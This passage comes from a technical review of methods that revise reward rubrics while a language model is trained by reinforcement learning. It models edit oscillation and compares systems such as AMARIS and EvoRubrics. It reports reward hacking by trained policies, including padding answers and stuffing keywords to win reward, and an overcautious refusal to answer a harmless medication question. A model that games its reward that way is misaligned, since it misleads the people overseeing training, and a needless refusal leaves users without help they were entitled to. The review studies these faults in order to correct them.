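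Sampling several responses to each prompt helps less than one might expect, because responses to the same prompt tend to share faults. A single group of responses is also an unreliable basis for revising a prompt's rubric. When Wang and colleagues sampled independent groups of eight responses to the same prompt, the 95th percentile of the variation in average reward was 10.2 points. For comparison, the best and worst responses within a group typically differed by 28 points. An updater that reacts to a five-point fall on one prompt is therefore quite likely reacting to sampling noise.

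Picking the worst reading also makes edits look more effective than they are. If five criteria all have a true failure rate of 30%, the highest of their five readings averages about 36.7%. In the next batch, the same criterion averages 30% again, even if the edit had no effect. Its failure rate appears to have dropped by nearly seven points, so the updater may treat the problem as solved and remove the criterion. This is regression to the mean, and it makes the updater more likely to undo its own edits.

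Suppose a weight follows the latest measured failure rate, the true rate never changes, and the readings are independent. Any change in the weight is then due to noise alone. Over three successive readings, the weight reverses direction if the middle reading is the highest or the lowest. Ignoring ties, the readings can fall in six equally likely orders, and the middle one is an extreme in four of them, so successive changes reverse direction two-thirds of the time. A random walk, in which a coin toss decides whether the weight moves up or down, would reverse only half the time.

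By the definition above, this is flicker, because the policy's behaviour doesn't cause it. It may also do limited harm, because when the push on the policy changes direction at almost every revision, most of it cancels before the responses change much. A rubric that pushes in one direction for seven revisions and then in the opposite direction for seven moves the policy much further, even though it reverses far less often.

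### Delay: correcting for too long

These slower swings can arise without any noise. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an updater that can look up records of earlier edits, some of which concern corrections that went too far. A rule against verbosity made some science answers too terse and their explanations less complete. In medicine, a broad penalty on refusals reduced generic refusals but later led to overly direct answers to high-risk questions about doses. A language model wrote these records, so they are weaker evidence than a measured length or refusal rate, and each covers only the first half of a cycle. They do show how a second half could start, since the obvious response to terse answers is to remove the rule against verbosity.

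Two equations illustrate how this can go on. They are a toy model, not a finding about trained models. Let $x(t)$ be the policy's tilt towards length at revision $t$, where 0 is the right length and positive values are too long. Let $u(t)$ be the rubric's tilt, positive when longer answers earn more reward. Then

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + a\,u(t),$$
$$u(t+1) = (1-d)\,u(t) - h\,x(t).$$

The number $a$ is how far the policy moves between two revisions for each unit of tilt in the rubric. A higher learning rate or more training between revisions would raise it. The number $h$ is how strongly the updater reacts to the lengths it observes. The damping, $d$, is the share of the rubric's existing tilt that disappears at each revision. With $d = 0$, every past edit remains until another edit cancels it.

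The table starts from answers that are too long ($x = 1$) and a neutral rubric ($u = 0$), with $a = 0.5$ and $h = 0.4$.

| Revision | Policy, $d=0$ | Rubric, $d=0$ | Policy, $d=0.3$ | Rubric, $d=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −1.12 | 0.46 | −0.80 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −1.28 | 0.06 | −0.74 |
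| 5 | −0.80 | −1.22 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 6 | −1.41 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
| 7 | −1.86 | −0.33 | −0.71 | 0.05 |
| 8 | −2.02 | 0.41 | −0.68 | 0.32 |

Without damping, the answers are close to the right length at revision 4, but the rubric's penalty on length, built up over four revisions, is then at its strongest. The updater starts to relax the penalty only after observing answers that are already too short. The remaining penalty keeps shortening them, and at revision 8 they are twice as far below the right length as they first were above it. Each edit was reasonable on its own, because it aimed to correct the fault the updater had just observed.

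The eigenvalues of the two equations determine how a disturbance grows and cycles from one revision to the next. With $d = 0$ they are $1 \pm i\sqrt{ah}$. The imaginary part makes the system cycle, and the absolute value, $\sqrt{1+ah}$, is the factor by which the swings grow per revision. Here $ah = 0.2$, so the factor is about 1.095, and the swings grow nearly fourfold over a full cycle of about 15 revisions. Making $h$ smaller slows the growth but can't stop it, because $1 + ah$ is above 1 for any positive $a$ and $h$.

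With damping, the factor for a cycling system becomes $\sqrt{1-d+ah}$, so the swings die out only if $ah$ is less than $d$. With $d = 0.3$, the factor is about 0.949, and the successive peaks are 1, −0.71 and 0.50. If the updater reacted twice as strongly, with $h = 0.8$, then $ah$ would be 0.4 and the swings would grow again despite the damping. Preventing any overshoot requires $d \ge 2\sqrt{ah}$, which is 0.89 for the original $h = 0.4$, so nearly all of the rubric's tilt would have to lapse at every revision.

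The model omits the drawback of that much damping. Its ideal rubric has no tilt, so nothing useful is lost when edits expire. A real rubric contains requirements that the policy always needs, and a rule that lets most edits expire will also remove those requirements unless something protects them.

It also assumes that the policy responds in proportion to the rubric's tilt. As the two-response example showed, dividing by the standard deviation can make the policy respond more like an on-off switch. If we replace $a\,u(t)$ with a step of 0.5 in the direction of $u(t)$, whatever the size of $u(t)$, and keep $h = 0.4$ and $d = 0.3$, the swings no longer die out. From the same starting point, the policy's tilt reaches −1.5 at revision 6 and then swings between −1.5 and 1.5, completing a cycle every 12 revisions. The damping shrinks the rubric's tilt, but even a small tilt still moves the policy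 by the full 0.5. Most rollout groups probably fall between the proportional and on-off versions, since their responses usually differ in more than length and completeness.

Noise and delay can together sustain oscillation. In the proportional model with $d = 0.3$, a single disturbance fades after a few cycles. But if every batch adds a chance error to the updater's reading of $x$, each error disturbs the loop again, and it keeps swinging irregularly. From the rubric alone, it would be hard to tell this loop from one that would keep swinging even without noise.

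### How to measure oscillation

The most direct measure of oscillation is the reversal rate, the share of edits that undo an earlier edit to the same criterion. Wang and colleagues divide training into windows of 100 steps and count an accepted rubric update as a reversal if it undoes an update to the same criterion from either of the last two times training used the prompt. In the last window, the rate was 1.6% for their full system, 14.1% without its check on proposed edits, and 22.3% with neither the check nor the memory of earlier edits. The full system accepted only 140 rubric updates in that window, so 1.6% is about two reversals.

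Wu and colleagues count a reversal when the updater deletes or merges a criterion, or moves its weight by at least 0.5 in the opposite direction, within eight steps of an earlier change. They report 118 reversals without memory and 75 with it. These are raw counts, so they also depend on how many edits each system made.

Both definitions cover only a short period. In Wang and colleagues' runs, each step draws 512 of 8,600 prompts, so a prompt comes up about once every 17 steps on average. In the filter-paper example, the criterion on naming the reaction was restored 130 steps after it was deleted, which is probably too long a gap to count as a reversal. The threshold of 0.5 also excludes small changes. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the updater lowered the weight for giving two relevant facts from 0.75 to 0.35. Undoing that edit would not count, and neither would swapping 1.01 and 0.99.

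A high reversal rate can also point to the wrong cause. A weight that follows pure noise reverses direction at 67% of its changes, while the rubric in the undamped model turns only twice in about 15 revisions, or 13% of the time. The slow cycle does more to the policy and scores lower. (These percentages cover successive changes to one weight. The published rate also includes edits to criteria that had no recent edit to undo, which pulls it down.)

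A second measure counts how often a new criterion matches one that the updater deleted earlier. Because it checks all earlier deletions, it catches cycles too slow to show up in a short window. Matches can be hard to identify because the updater may reword a criterion, for example by restoring "the answer is brief" as "avoids unnecessary detail". The measure also misses criteria that stay in the rubric while their weights rise and fall.

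Some systems bring criteria back on purpose. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that revises the software around an agent, such as its prompts, tools and memory, without changing the model's weights. A criterion becomes dormant once the failures it describes stop appearing, and can be reactivated if they recur. A single reactivation probably means that the agent relapsed, but if the same criterion goes dormant and returns many times, the system may be cycling. The dormant list makes these returns easy to count because a reactivated criterion keeps its name.

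**Distance between versions.** A third measure compares the distance between rubric versions one edit apart with the distance between versions two edits apart. One simple distance is the fraction of all distinct criteria in the two versions that appear in only one of them. Suppose a rubric has six criteria and the updater keeps removing and restoring one of them. Versions one edit apart are at a distance of 1/6, or 0.17, and versions two edits apart are identical, at a distance of 0. If each edit instead replaces a different one of the original six with a new criterion, the distances are 0.29 and 0.50. If each version is an independent random draw from the same set of possible rubrics, the two distances are equal on average.

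Comparing the two distances distinguishes quick back-and-forth edits from steady change and random redrawing, but it doesn't detect slow cycles. In the undamped model, versions two revisions apart usually differ more than neighbouring ones, as they would under drift, and the return to earlier versions is visible only between versions about 15 revisions apart. The distance also ignores weights, and it counts a reworded criterion as new unless the comparison matches criteria by meaning.

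**Changes in order.** None of these measures detects when a small change in weights reverses which of two responses scores higher. To detect this, the judge can score the same stored responses under both versions of the rubric, and one can count the pairs whose order changes. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the order flip rate, to test how stable rewards are when the judge's verdicts vary. Scoring the responses twice with an unchanged rubric gives a baseline, and only flips beyond that baseline are due to the edit. The measure needs extra calls to the judge, and its result depends on which responses are stored. For example, two rubrics may rank responses from before the policy learned to be brief in the same order, but rank its current answers very differently.

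All four measures, including both published figures for reversals, describe the rubric or the reward, so they can't establish oscillation without a record of what the policy writes. That record could be the average length and completeness of its answers to a fixed set of prompts after every revision, scored by a rubric that never changes. If length rises and falls as the brevity criterion changes over several cycles, that is good evidence of oscillation.

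Such a record doesn't show whether the edits cause the swings, since the updater may be following swings that have another source. Tian and colleagues used a design that could answer this, though for a different purpose. They trained two copies of the policy from one checkpoint on the same data in the same order, one with the original shared rubric and one with the revised version. The revised rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints they tried. The same comparison would work when an updater restores a deleted criterion. If answers get shorter only in the copy trained with the restored criterion, the edit is causing the swing, but if they get shorter in both, the policy was already returning to shorter answers without it.

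## Memory and averaging over past training steps

An updater that receives only the latest responses has no record of whether it has restored the same criterion before. A written history of earlier faults and edits could stop it from repeating a correction that has already gone too far. Averaging measurements over several steps also uses past data, but to reduce noise, and it means the updater acts partly on outdated evidence.

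### One update in AMARIS

Wu and colleagues designed AMARIS to keep a written record of the whole training run and consult it before each edit. In the default set-up, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trains for 400 steps with GRPO. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scores and diagnoses the responses, and GPT-5.1 does the rest. With a global rubric, an update runs as follows:

1. GPT-OSS-120B scores each response against the current rubric and then writes a diagnosis. It looks for signs of reward hacking, judges whether the performance is normal for this stage of training, and suggests which criteria may have encouraged a fault. Where a reference answer exists, the model sees that too.
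2. GPT-5.1 condenses the diagnoses into one summary of the step, working in chunks of 32 and then merging the results. The summary lists recurring patterns, the main risk of reward hacking, the weakest criterion and any signs of saturation.
3. The system retrieves the summaries of the last four steps. GPT-5.1 also writes search queries, ten by default, to find similar records from any point in the run. In one medical case the query was "refusal penalty backfire unsafe dosing advice".
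4. GPT-5.1 reads the rubric, the new summary and the retrieved text, and chooses a type of update. A defensive update corrects a fault or closes a loophole, a curriculum update raises the standard once criteria have saturated, and a maintenance update makes few changes or none. Any of the six kinds of edit can follow, except to the wording of a few protected anchor criteria.
5. GPT-5.1 writes a record of the edits, the history it consulted, the intended effect and the lessons to keep. The record goes into the memory, where later searches can find it.

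With per-instance rubrics, each prompt also has its own memory.

GPT-5.1 writes down the lessons of an edit before the policy has trained on the new rubric, so the record can't include the edit's result. That result can only appear in later summaries, and a later update has to connect it to the edit. The four recent summaries describe the policy's behaviour but don't include the edit records, so the updater receives the record of its last edit only if a search returns it.

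Some of the instructions also work against damping. If one chunk of diagnoses reports reward hacking with high confidence, the merged summary must show a raised risk for the whole batch, which is closer to taking the worst of several noisy readings than their average. In a defensive update, GPT-5.1 must check whether the same hack has appeared before and, if so, apply a stronger penalty than last time. This is sensible if the first penalty was too weak, but if the hack came back because a later edit removed the penalty, escalation amounts to a larger $h$ in the two-equation model and adds to the oscillation. Another instruction supports damping, which is to make minor changes or none while the policy is learning well.

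An update takes about 11 minutes and 2.7 million tokens on average. Diagnosing responses takes 63% of the time, while writing the queries and searching the memory together take about 4%.

### What memory adds to the scores

Wu and colleagues trained the same model with four versions of the global rubric to separate the effect of memory from the effect of revision itself. They produced the initial rubric by running the AMARIS procedure on the first batch with an empty memory. The table gives percentages or scores out of 100. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and WritingBench tests general writing.

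| Rubric in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 57.1 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
| Final AMARIS rubric, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 59.9 |
| Revised with memory (AMARIS) | 41.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 60.3 |

The model scored 35.0 on GPQA-Diamond before reinforcement learning. Training on the fixed initial rubric raised the score by 3.9 points, more than the further 2.3 points AMARIS added.

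Averaged over all seven benchmarks in the study, revising the rubric gained only 0.2 points over the initial rubric without memory and 1.7 points with it. Using the final AMARIS rubric from the first step, without further revision, gained 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a better rubric rather than from changing it while the policy trained. Kim and colleagues' experiments with MPO did not include this comparison. However, obtaining the final rubric still requires a full AMARIS run.

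Wu and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as the benefit of a curriculum, in which different stages of training need different criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, where scores are averaged over ten measurements, the gap is 0.3 points, or less than one question. With per-instance rubrics it is again 0.3 points (41.5 against 41.2). The revised rubric is ahead or tied on every benchmark in both settings, but a difference this small could easily come from the particular training runs.

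The published spreads are not enough to settle this. Wu and colleagues report 41.1 ± 0.95 on GPQA-Diamond for AMARIS with a global rubric. They got that spread by evaluating one trained checkpoint five times, so it reflects randomness in answering and scoring, not how much the result would vary if they retrained the model. Guan and colleagues instead report standard deviations over three training seeds.

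The retrieval experiments give a rough idea of the missing spread. They vary how much history the updater receives, and with a global rubric the scores were:

| Retrieved history | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Last two summaries | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Last four summaries | 40.1 | 35.1 |
| Last eight summaries | 40.1 | 35.2 |
| Ten searches, no recent summaries | 39.8 | 35.3 |
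| Last four summaries and ten searches | 41.1 | 35.6 |

Increasing the number of summaries from two to four added 0.7 points on both benchmarks, and using more than four added almost nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that four summaries are enough to follow the recent course of training and prevent oscillating edits. However, benchmark scores don't show whether the edits oscillated. With per-instance rubrics, scores fell slightly when the number of summaries rose from two to four, from 39.9 to 39.8 on GPQA-Diamond and from 34.8 to 34.5 on HealthBench.

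The per-instance runs on instruction following used a training set of 35,622 prompts, which 400 steps of 256 prompts would go through fewer than three times. When a prompt came up for the last time, its memory could hold at most two earlier summaries, so the settings that retrieve up to two, four, six or eight summaries should all have returned the same text. The four settings still scored between 80.4 and 81.1 on IFEval and between 85.8 and 86.5 on InfoBench, two tests of instruction following. If the runs did go through the whole training set in order, differences of 0.7 points can arise with no real change in method, and the gain from two summaries to four is no larger than that.

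The evidence that memory helps overall is more convincing. With a global rubric, the full system beats the version without memory on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and per-instance rubrics show the same pattern. Memory also seems to matter more than the strength of the updater. With memory and GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the updater, the policy scored 40.6 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 39.2 with GPT-5.1 and no memory. The GPT-4o setup also scored higher on five of the other six benchmarks, in some cases only slightly.

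### From defensive updates to maintenance

Wu and colleagues also classified the updates in three runs with global rubrics, one each in science, medicine and instruction following. Each run had 400 steps, which gives 240 updates in each row of the table.

| Steps | Defensive | Curriculum | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 52.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| 81–160 | 38.3% | 42.1% | 19.6% |
| 161–240 | 23.8% | 52.9% | 23.3% |
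| 241–320 | 15.8% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| 321–400 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 75.0% |

They describe a progression from correcting faults, through raising standards, to a stable rubric. The faults that prompted defensive updates did become rarer. Length gaming, in which the policy pads its answers to earn reward, was the main fault in 31 updates in the first 80 steps and in four updates in the last 80. Keyword stuffing declined less. It fell from 12 updates to four by the middle of training, then rose slightly to six and then five.

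Maintenance updates change rubrics more than their name suggests. Across the three runs, the 453 maintenance updates contained 1,124 edits, or about 2.5 each, compared with 2.9 for defensive updates and 3.3 for curriculum updates. Most of the maintenance edits changed weights or wording, but they also included 229 of the study's 286 deletions. A rubric can therefore be in maintenance for most of the last 80 steps and still change at nearly every step.

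The progression might also have happened without memory. As a policy stops making its early mistakes, an updater has less to correct. The updater's instructions also include the current step and the total number of steps, which may have led GPT-5.1 to make more cautious edits near the end of training. Classifying the updates from the runs without memory would show how much of the pattern depends on memory.

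In 116 of the maintenance updates analysed, the main reason for holding back was that a recent edit was still under evaluation. Waiting is a plausible defence against overcorrection, because it makes the updater less likely to add another correction before the effect of the last one is known.

### Does memory reduce oscillating edits?

AMARIS's evidence on this point is a count and not just a description. The totals of 118 and 75 short-term reversals, mentioned earlier, break down by domain as follows:

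| Domain | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 44 | 27 |
| Medicine | 39 | 26 |
| Instruction following | 35 | 22 |
| Total | 118 | 75 |

The total fell by 36%. If reversals were independent, chance would produce a difference of around 14 between two such totals, and the observed difference is 43. Reversals probably come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation because each domain shows a similar drop.

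It is less clear whether memory made each edit more reliable. The three runs with memory made 3,480 edits, about 2.2% of which were reversals. Wu and colleagues don't give the total for the runs without memory. If the updater made about 4.6 edits per step in those runs, compared with 2.9 with memory, the reversal rate would have been the same, and memory would only have reduced the number of edits. The count also omits cases where the updater deletes a criterion and soon writes it again, because creating a criterion doesn't count as a reversal.

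The case studies suggest how memory could prevent a reversal. In the medical example, a user has missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asks whether to double the next one. The policy refuses to advise and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The rubric encourages this by rewarding responses that avoid dose changes, recommend a consultation and use cautious language.

The search for similar cases returned the record, mentioned earlier, of a broad refusal penalty that had gone too far, and another of a narrower correction that had worked. The updater then added the obvious fix, a penalty for refusing, but limited it to refusals of clearly harmless requests that offer neither next steps nor a reason. This penalty has a weight of 0.75. In the same update, it lowered the weight for recommending a consultation from 0.75 to 0.40 and for cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25.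 It also added a criterion worth 0.90 for giving standard guidance together with warning signs that need medical care. Under the revised rubric, the policy's answer tells the user not to double the dose and explains what to do instead.

In a science case, recent summaries showed that smaller edits had not stopped the policy from repeating its final answer under several headings. Three criteria, covering the answer's heading, presence and completeness, each gave credit to these responses. The updater merged them into one criterion that requires a single complete answer block. Its weight of 3.5 is the sum of the three old weights, so the total reward available for structure stayed the same, but an answer with duplicate blocks no longer earned part of it.

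Wu and colleagues chose these examples, and each shows one response before an update and one after it. They don't show whether GPT-5.1 would have written a narrow refusal penalty without the retrieved records. Running the updater twice on the same rubric and summary, once with the memory and once without, would test this and require no extra training.

An independent rating supports the simpler claim that memory improves the rubric's text. GPT-5.4 compared three anonymous rubrics for each case and preferred the final AMARIS rubric 68% of the time, the final rubric from a run without memory 24%, and the initial rubric 8%. This result fits the strong performance of the fixed final rubric, but it doesn't show whether the reversals themselves were harmful. Training a fresh policy on the fixed final rubric from the run without memory would help test this. If that policy scored much higher than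 39.1 on GPQA-Diamond, the changes during training were probably harmful. If it scored about the same, the weaker result came from the rubric's content.

### SibylSense: a memory of tested criteria

AMARIS stores what went wrong and what the updater did about it. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) stores criteria together with evidence of how well they work. The weights of its rubric generator, Qwen3-32B, stay fixed, so the generator improves only because the memory it reads before writing a rubric improves.

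The method starts from eight prompts with expert answers and four answers to each prompt from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For each criterion $r$ that the generator writes, GPT-4o judges whether the expert answer $o^*$ and the model's answers $o$ satisfy it. The criterion's reward is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left[v(o^*, r) - v(o, r)\right] - \sigma,$$

where $v$ is the judge's score, $O$ is the set of model answers and $\sigma$ is a penalty for inconsistent judgements, which can be left out when the judge only answers yes or no. A criterion that the expert answer meets and all four model answers fail gets a reward of 1. One that every answer meets gets 0, and one that the expert answer fails can get a negative reward.

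The memory groups criteria into categories such as formatting or directness, and stores each criterion's text, its mean reward and the prompts that produced that reward. Before the generator writes the next rubric, the system retrieves the best criteria from every category, for example the top half. Ranking within categories prevents one high-scoring type of criterion from displacing the others. During the first eight rounds, the generator also receives the expert answers. After that it has only the model's answers and the memory, as it will when it writes rubrics for new prompts.

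A rubric may earn a high reward only because the model's answers are easy to beat. SibylSense therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to satisfy the current criteria, then tests its rubrics on that policy's new answers instead of the old ones. Criteria that the policy has learned to satisfy no longer separate its answers from the expert's, so the rewards for those criteria fall and the generator has to find other differences.

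In one example, a patient has had stroke symptoms for five hours because of a blocked large artery. Before the probe, the highest-rated criteria in memory concerned things like plain formatting and leaving out extra detail. The trained policy then produced detailed, plausible answers that didn't clearly explain why removing the clot was better than a clot-dissolving drug. In response, the generator wrote a criterion requiring a comparison with the alternatives, and it received a reward of 0.583.

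To test whether the rubrics help training, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them and compared it with the untrained model. The judge, o4-mini, treated the expert answer as the standard. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Source of rubrics | Medical questions | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Written from a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense without the probe | 56.0% | 52.6% |
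| SibylSense with the probe | 60.6% | 52.9% |

The probe helped in medicine, but the 0.3-point gain on summaries of government reports is negligible. The medical gains may also partly reflect style. SibylSense favours whatever distinguishes expert answers from the model's, and its best medical criteria included writing a single paragraph without markdown formatting. The judge in medicine was told not to reward detail or breadth missing from the expert answer, so a policy that learned to write in the same brief style would win more often even if its medical reasoning were no better.

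A memory can also preserve mistakes. In the summarization task, the generator first wrote a criterion against excessive detail on funding figures, which received a reward of 0.167. In a later version, which received 0.500, the criterion was that a summary "avoids introducing query-specific numerical data or examples" not directly stated in the report. Xu and colleagues present this as a narrow rule becoming a general one. However, the generator's reasoning suggests that it confused a requirement for rubrics with one for summaries, because it went from the premise that a rubric has to be independent of the particular query to the conclusion that the summaries should avoid query-specific figures. The criterion scored well for an unrelated reason, which was that the expert summaries did contain fewer figures. The generator later copied it word for word into a rubric for another report.

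Xu and colleagues measured how well the rubrics separate answers and train a policy, but not how often criteria enter and leave the rubrics. The design limits rapid reversals because the memory stabilizes on one set of answers before the policy changes. A criterion that is no longer retrieved stays in the bank with its supporting evidence, so if the policy returns to an earlier fault, the criterion can become useful again without the generator having to rediscover it.

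Other systems keep a memory of criteria during the policy's own training. Guan and colleagues give each prompt a pool of criteria that the generator wrote on earlier visits, retest them on every new group of responses and retire the saturated ones. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, shares one pool across all prompts. A criterion enters the pool only if its scores agree with whether the agent reached a correct result. The system then tracks that agreement, and how well the criterion separates good attempts from bad ones, over its entire time in the pool.

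### The trade-off between noise and delay

ARBOR's long-term signals and SibylSense's mean rewards are numerical summaries of past evidence, so they react slowly to change. If a criterion separates responses perfectly for 100 steps and then not at all for another 100, its lifetime average is still 0.5 out of 1. An average over a shorter window reacts sooner but is noisier. Tian and colleagues use the latest three steps as evidence when they revise a shared rubric.

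Averaging a criterion's failure rate over $n$ independent batches divides the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$, provided the policy doesn't change in the meantime. In the earlier example of a criterion that fails 30% of the time, one batch of 64 responses gave a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Averaging four batches halves this to 2.9 points.

The policy changes between revisions, and the last $n$ readings are on average $(n-1)/2$ revisions old, or 1.5 revisions for four batches. If the failure rate falls by 2 points per revision, the four-batch average is 3 points too high. Its total error is then about $\sqrt{2.9^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.1$ points, which is still smaller than the error from a single batch. If the rate falls by more than about 3.3 points per revision, the latest batch alone is more accurate.

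Delay does more harm when the rubric and the policy keep responding to each other. In the two-equation model of such a loop, the updater reacts to the policy's latest tilt towards length, $x(t)$. With $ah = 0.2$ and damping of $d = 0.25$, each swing shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - 0.25 + 0.2} \approx 0.975$ per revision, and the loop settles. Now let the updater react to the average of the last two values instead:

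$$u(t+1) = (1-d)\,u(t) - h\,\frac{x(t) + x(t-1)}{2}.$$

The factor is then the largest absolute value among the solutions of $\lambda^3 - 1.75\lambda^2 + 0.85\lambda + 0.1 = 0$, which is about 1.015, so the swings now grow by roughly 24% over each cycle of 15 revisions. The loop no longer settles, even though the evidence is only half a revision older on average.

| Batches averaged | Standard error of the reading | Noise in the rubric's tilt | Change in swings per revision | Damping needed to settle |
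|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 100% | × 0.975 | above 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 94% | × 1.015 | above 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 85% | × 1.057 | above 0.40 |

The third column, which leaves out the policy's response, shows that averaging also helps less than the standard error suggests. Four batches halve the error in each reading but reduce the noise in the rubric by only 15%. The reason is that the rubric already combines past evidence. If it starts neutral, repeated use of the original equation gives

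$$u(t+1) = -h\left[x(t) + (1-d)\,x(t-1) + (1-d)^2\,x(t-2) + \dots\right],$$

so every earlier reading still has some influence. With a moving average, the error in one batch enters four successive updates at a quarter of its strength, and the rubric adds most of it up again.

Reacting less strongly works better in this model. Halving $h$ while using only the latest batch halves the direct effect of noise on the rubric and improves the factor for the swings from 0.975 to 0.922, but real faults take longer to correct. An updater that averages four batches can still settle at $d = 0.25$, but only if it lowers $h$ from 0.4 to less than about 0.23.

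These figures come from a simple model, and there is little direct evidence from training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* compares ways of estimating how difficult each criterion is, which the reward depends on. One version used pass rates in the current batch and another used stored responses. Both finished 1.0 to 1.2 points behind a version that predicted difficulty from the criterion's text, so they were within about 0.2 points of each other. The age of the evidence made little difference in that experiment, but the experiment changed only the scoring of criteria, not their wording.

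This trade-off applies only partly to AMARIS, which retrieves text instead of averaging numbers. A record that an earlier refusal penalty led to unsafe answers shows how the policy responded to an edit, which an average of failure rates can't show. Unlike a moving average, the four recent summaries could also help by showing which way the policy is heading. In the model, an updater that reacts to the latest value plus the latest change, $2x(t) - x(t-1)$, multiplies the size of the swings by 0.870 per revision, compared with 0.975 for the latest value alone. That reading is also noisier, with a standard error of 12.8 points instead of 5.7.

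It is unknown whether GPT-5.1 uses the summaries to identify a trend or blends them into a general impression. One could test this by removing the step numbers and shuffling the four summaries, which would keep the evidence the same but remove its order. If reversals then became more common, the order must have been helping to prevent them.

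## When to revise: every step, in fixed phases, or on a trigger

Even an updater with a record of its past edits can revise the rubric at the wrong time. Revising after every training step gives the policy little time to respond to the previous edit, but waiting longer keeps the policy training against criteria that may no longer distinguish between its answers. Existing methods revise at every step, alternate between fixed phases of policy training and rubric training, or revise when a measurement crosses a threshold.

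Several of these methods train a rubric generator, a model that writes a new rubric for each prompt, instead of editing rubric text. A revision is then an update to the generator's weights. Researchers call this co-evolution when the policy trains alongside the generator.

### Every step

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, update the policy and the generator at every training step. Both use the same base model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and each role has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. For each prompt, a step runs as follows:

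1. The policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics.
2. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, which gives 16 scores $S_{ij}$.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics. If the rubrics vary independently, this halves the noise that comes from sampling one rubric and not another.
4. GRPO updates the policy's adapter and then the generator's.

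The generator's reward for rubric $j$ gives equal weight to four terms. The first is the spread of the scores that the rubric gives to the $M$ answers:

$$r_j^{\text{disc}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(S_{ij}-\bar S_j\right)^2}.$$

The second rewards criteria that differ in meaning from one another. The third rewards similarity to a human-written rubric for the same prompt. For the fourth, the policy rewrites its answers given the new rubric, and the generator's reward is the average improvement under the human-written rubric.

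Ding and colleagues call this process adversarial because a rubric that separates the answers exposes the policy's remaining weaknesses. But the spread term doesn't depend on which answers score higher. A rubric that gives four answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a spread of 0.4, and so does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The generator could therefore reverse its preferences from one step to the next without losing any of this reward, so only the two terms that use the human-written rubric can prevent reversals.

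The policies were trained on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 harder ones. The table shows the percentage of available points each policy earned.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.8 | 34.3 |
| Human-written rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, as re-implemented by Ding and colleagues | 8.0 | 37.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 42.3 |

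With the smaller model, versions of EvoRubrics that dropped one or all of the generator's reward terms scored between 29.1% and 34.5%. One of these versions froze the generator, so training the generator added at least 2.2 points.

The evidence for stability is much weaker. Ding and colleagues contrast the "stable rewards" of their method with the unstable rewards of fixed rubrics, but they report neither the number of reversals nor how much the rewards fluctuate. They also ran each experiment only once. In the OnlineRubrics row, the same method fell far below its starting point with one model and gained over three points with the other, which suggests how much can go wrong in a single run.

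None of their experiments slowed the generator's updates while keeping everything else the same, so the results show that revising at every step can work, but not that it works better than revising less often. The human-written rubrics may matter more than the timing. A version without them still reached 34.0% on HealthBench, but it scored 4.84 out of 10 on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. The full method scored 7.11 and the untrained model 6.82.

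Updates at every step can also be small. The generator's learning rate was a quarter of the policy's, so its rubrics probably changed only slightly between steps.

### Fixed phases

*EvoLM* trains a single Qwen3-8B model as both policy and rubric generator, alternating between the two roles in phases of 50 steps. The model trains first as the policy, with the rubric generator frozen, and then as the generator, with the policy frozen. The judge, a much smaller Qwen3-1.7B model, never changes.

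The generator needs pairs of responses in which one is better, and in the main runs it gets them without any human labels. Each pair consists of a current response and one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and the method assumes that the later one is better. The generator's reward is

$$0.7\,\left[J(a^+) - J(a^-)\right] + 0.3\,F,$$

where $J(a^+)$ and $J(a^-)$ are the judge's scores for the later and earlier response under the new rubric, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise.

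This assumption causes a problem when the policy has overcorrected. If its answers have become too terse over the last 50 steps, the terse answer still counts as the better one, and the generator earns reward for criteria that favour it. Such criteria would push the policy further towards terseness. This makes drift more likely than oscillation, since the pair gives the generator no evidence that the policy has gone too far.

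*EvoLM* also tests phase length. The policy column shows the average score across twelve benchmarks, and the rubric column shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better response.

| Steps per phase | Policy | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 68.5 | 44.5 |
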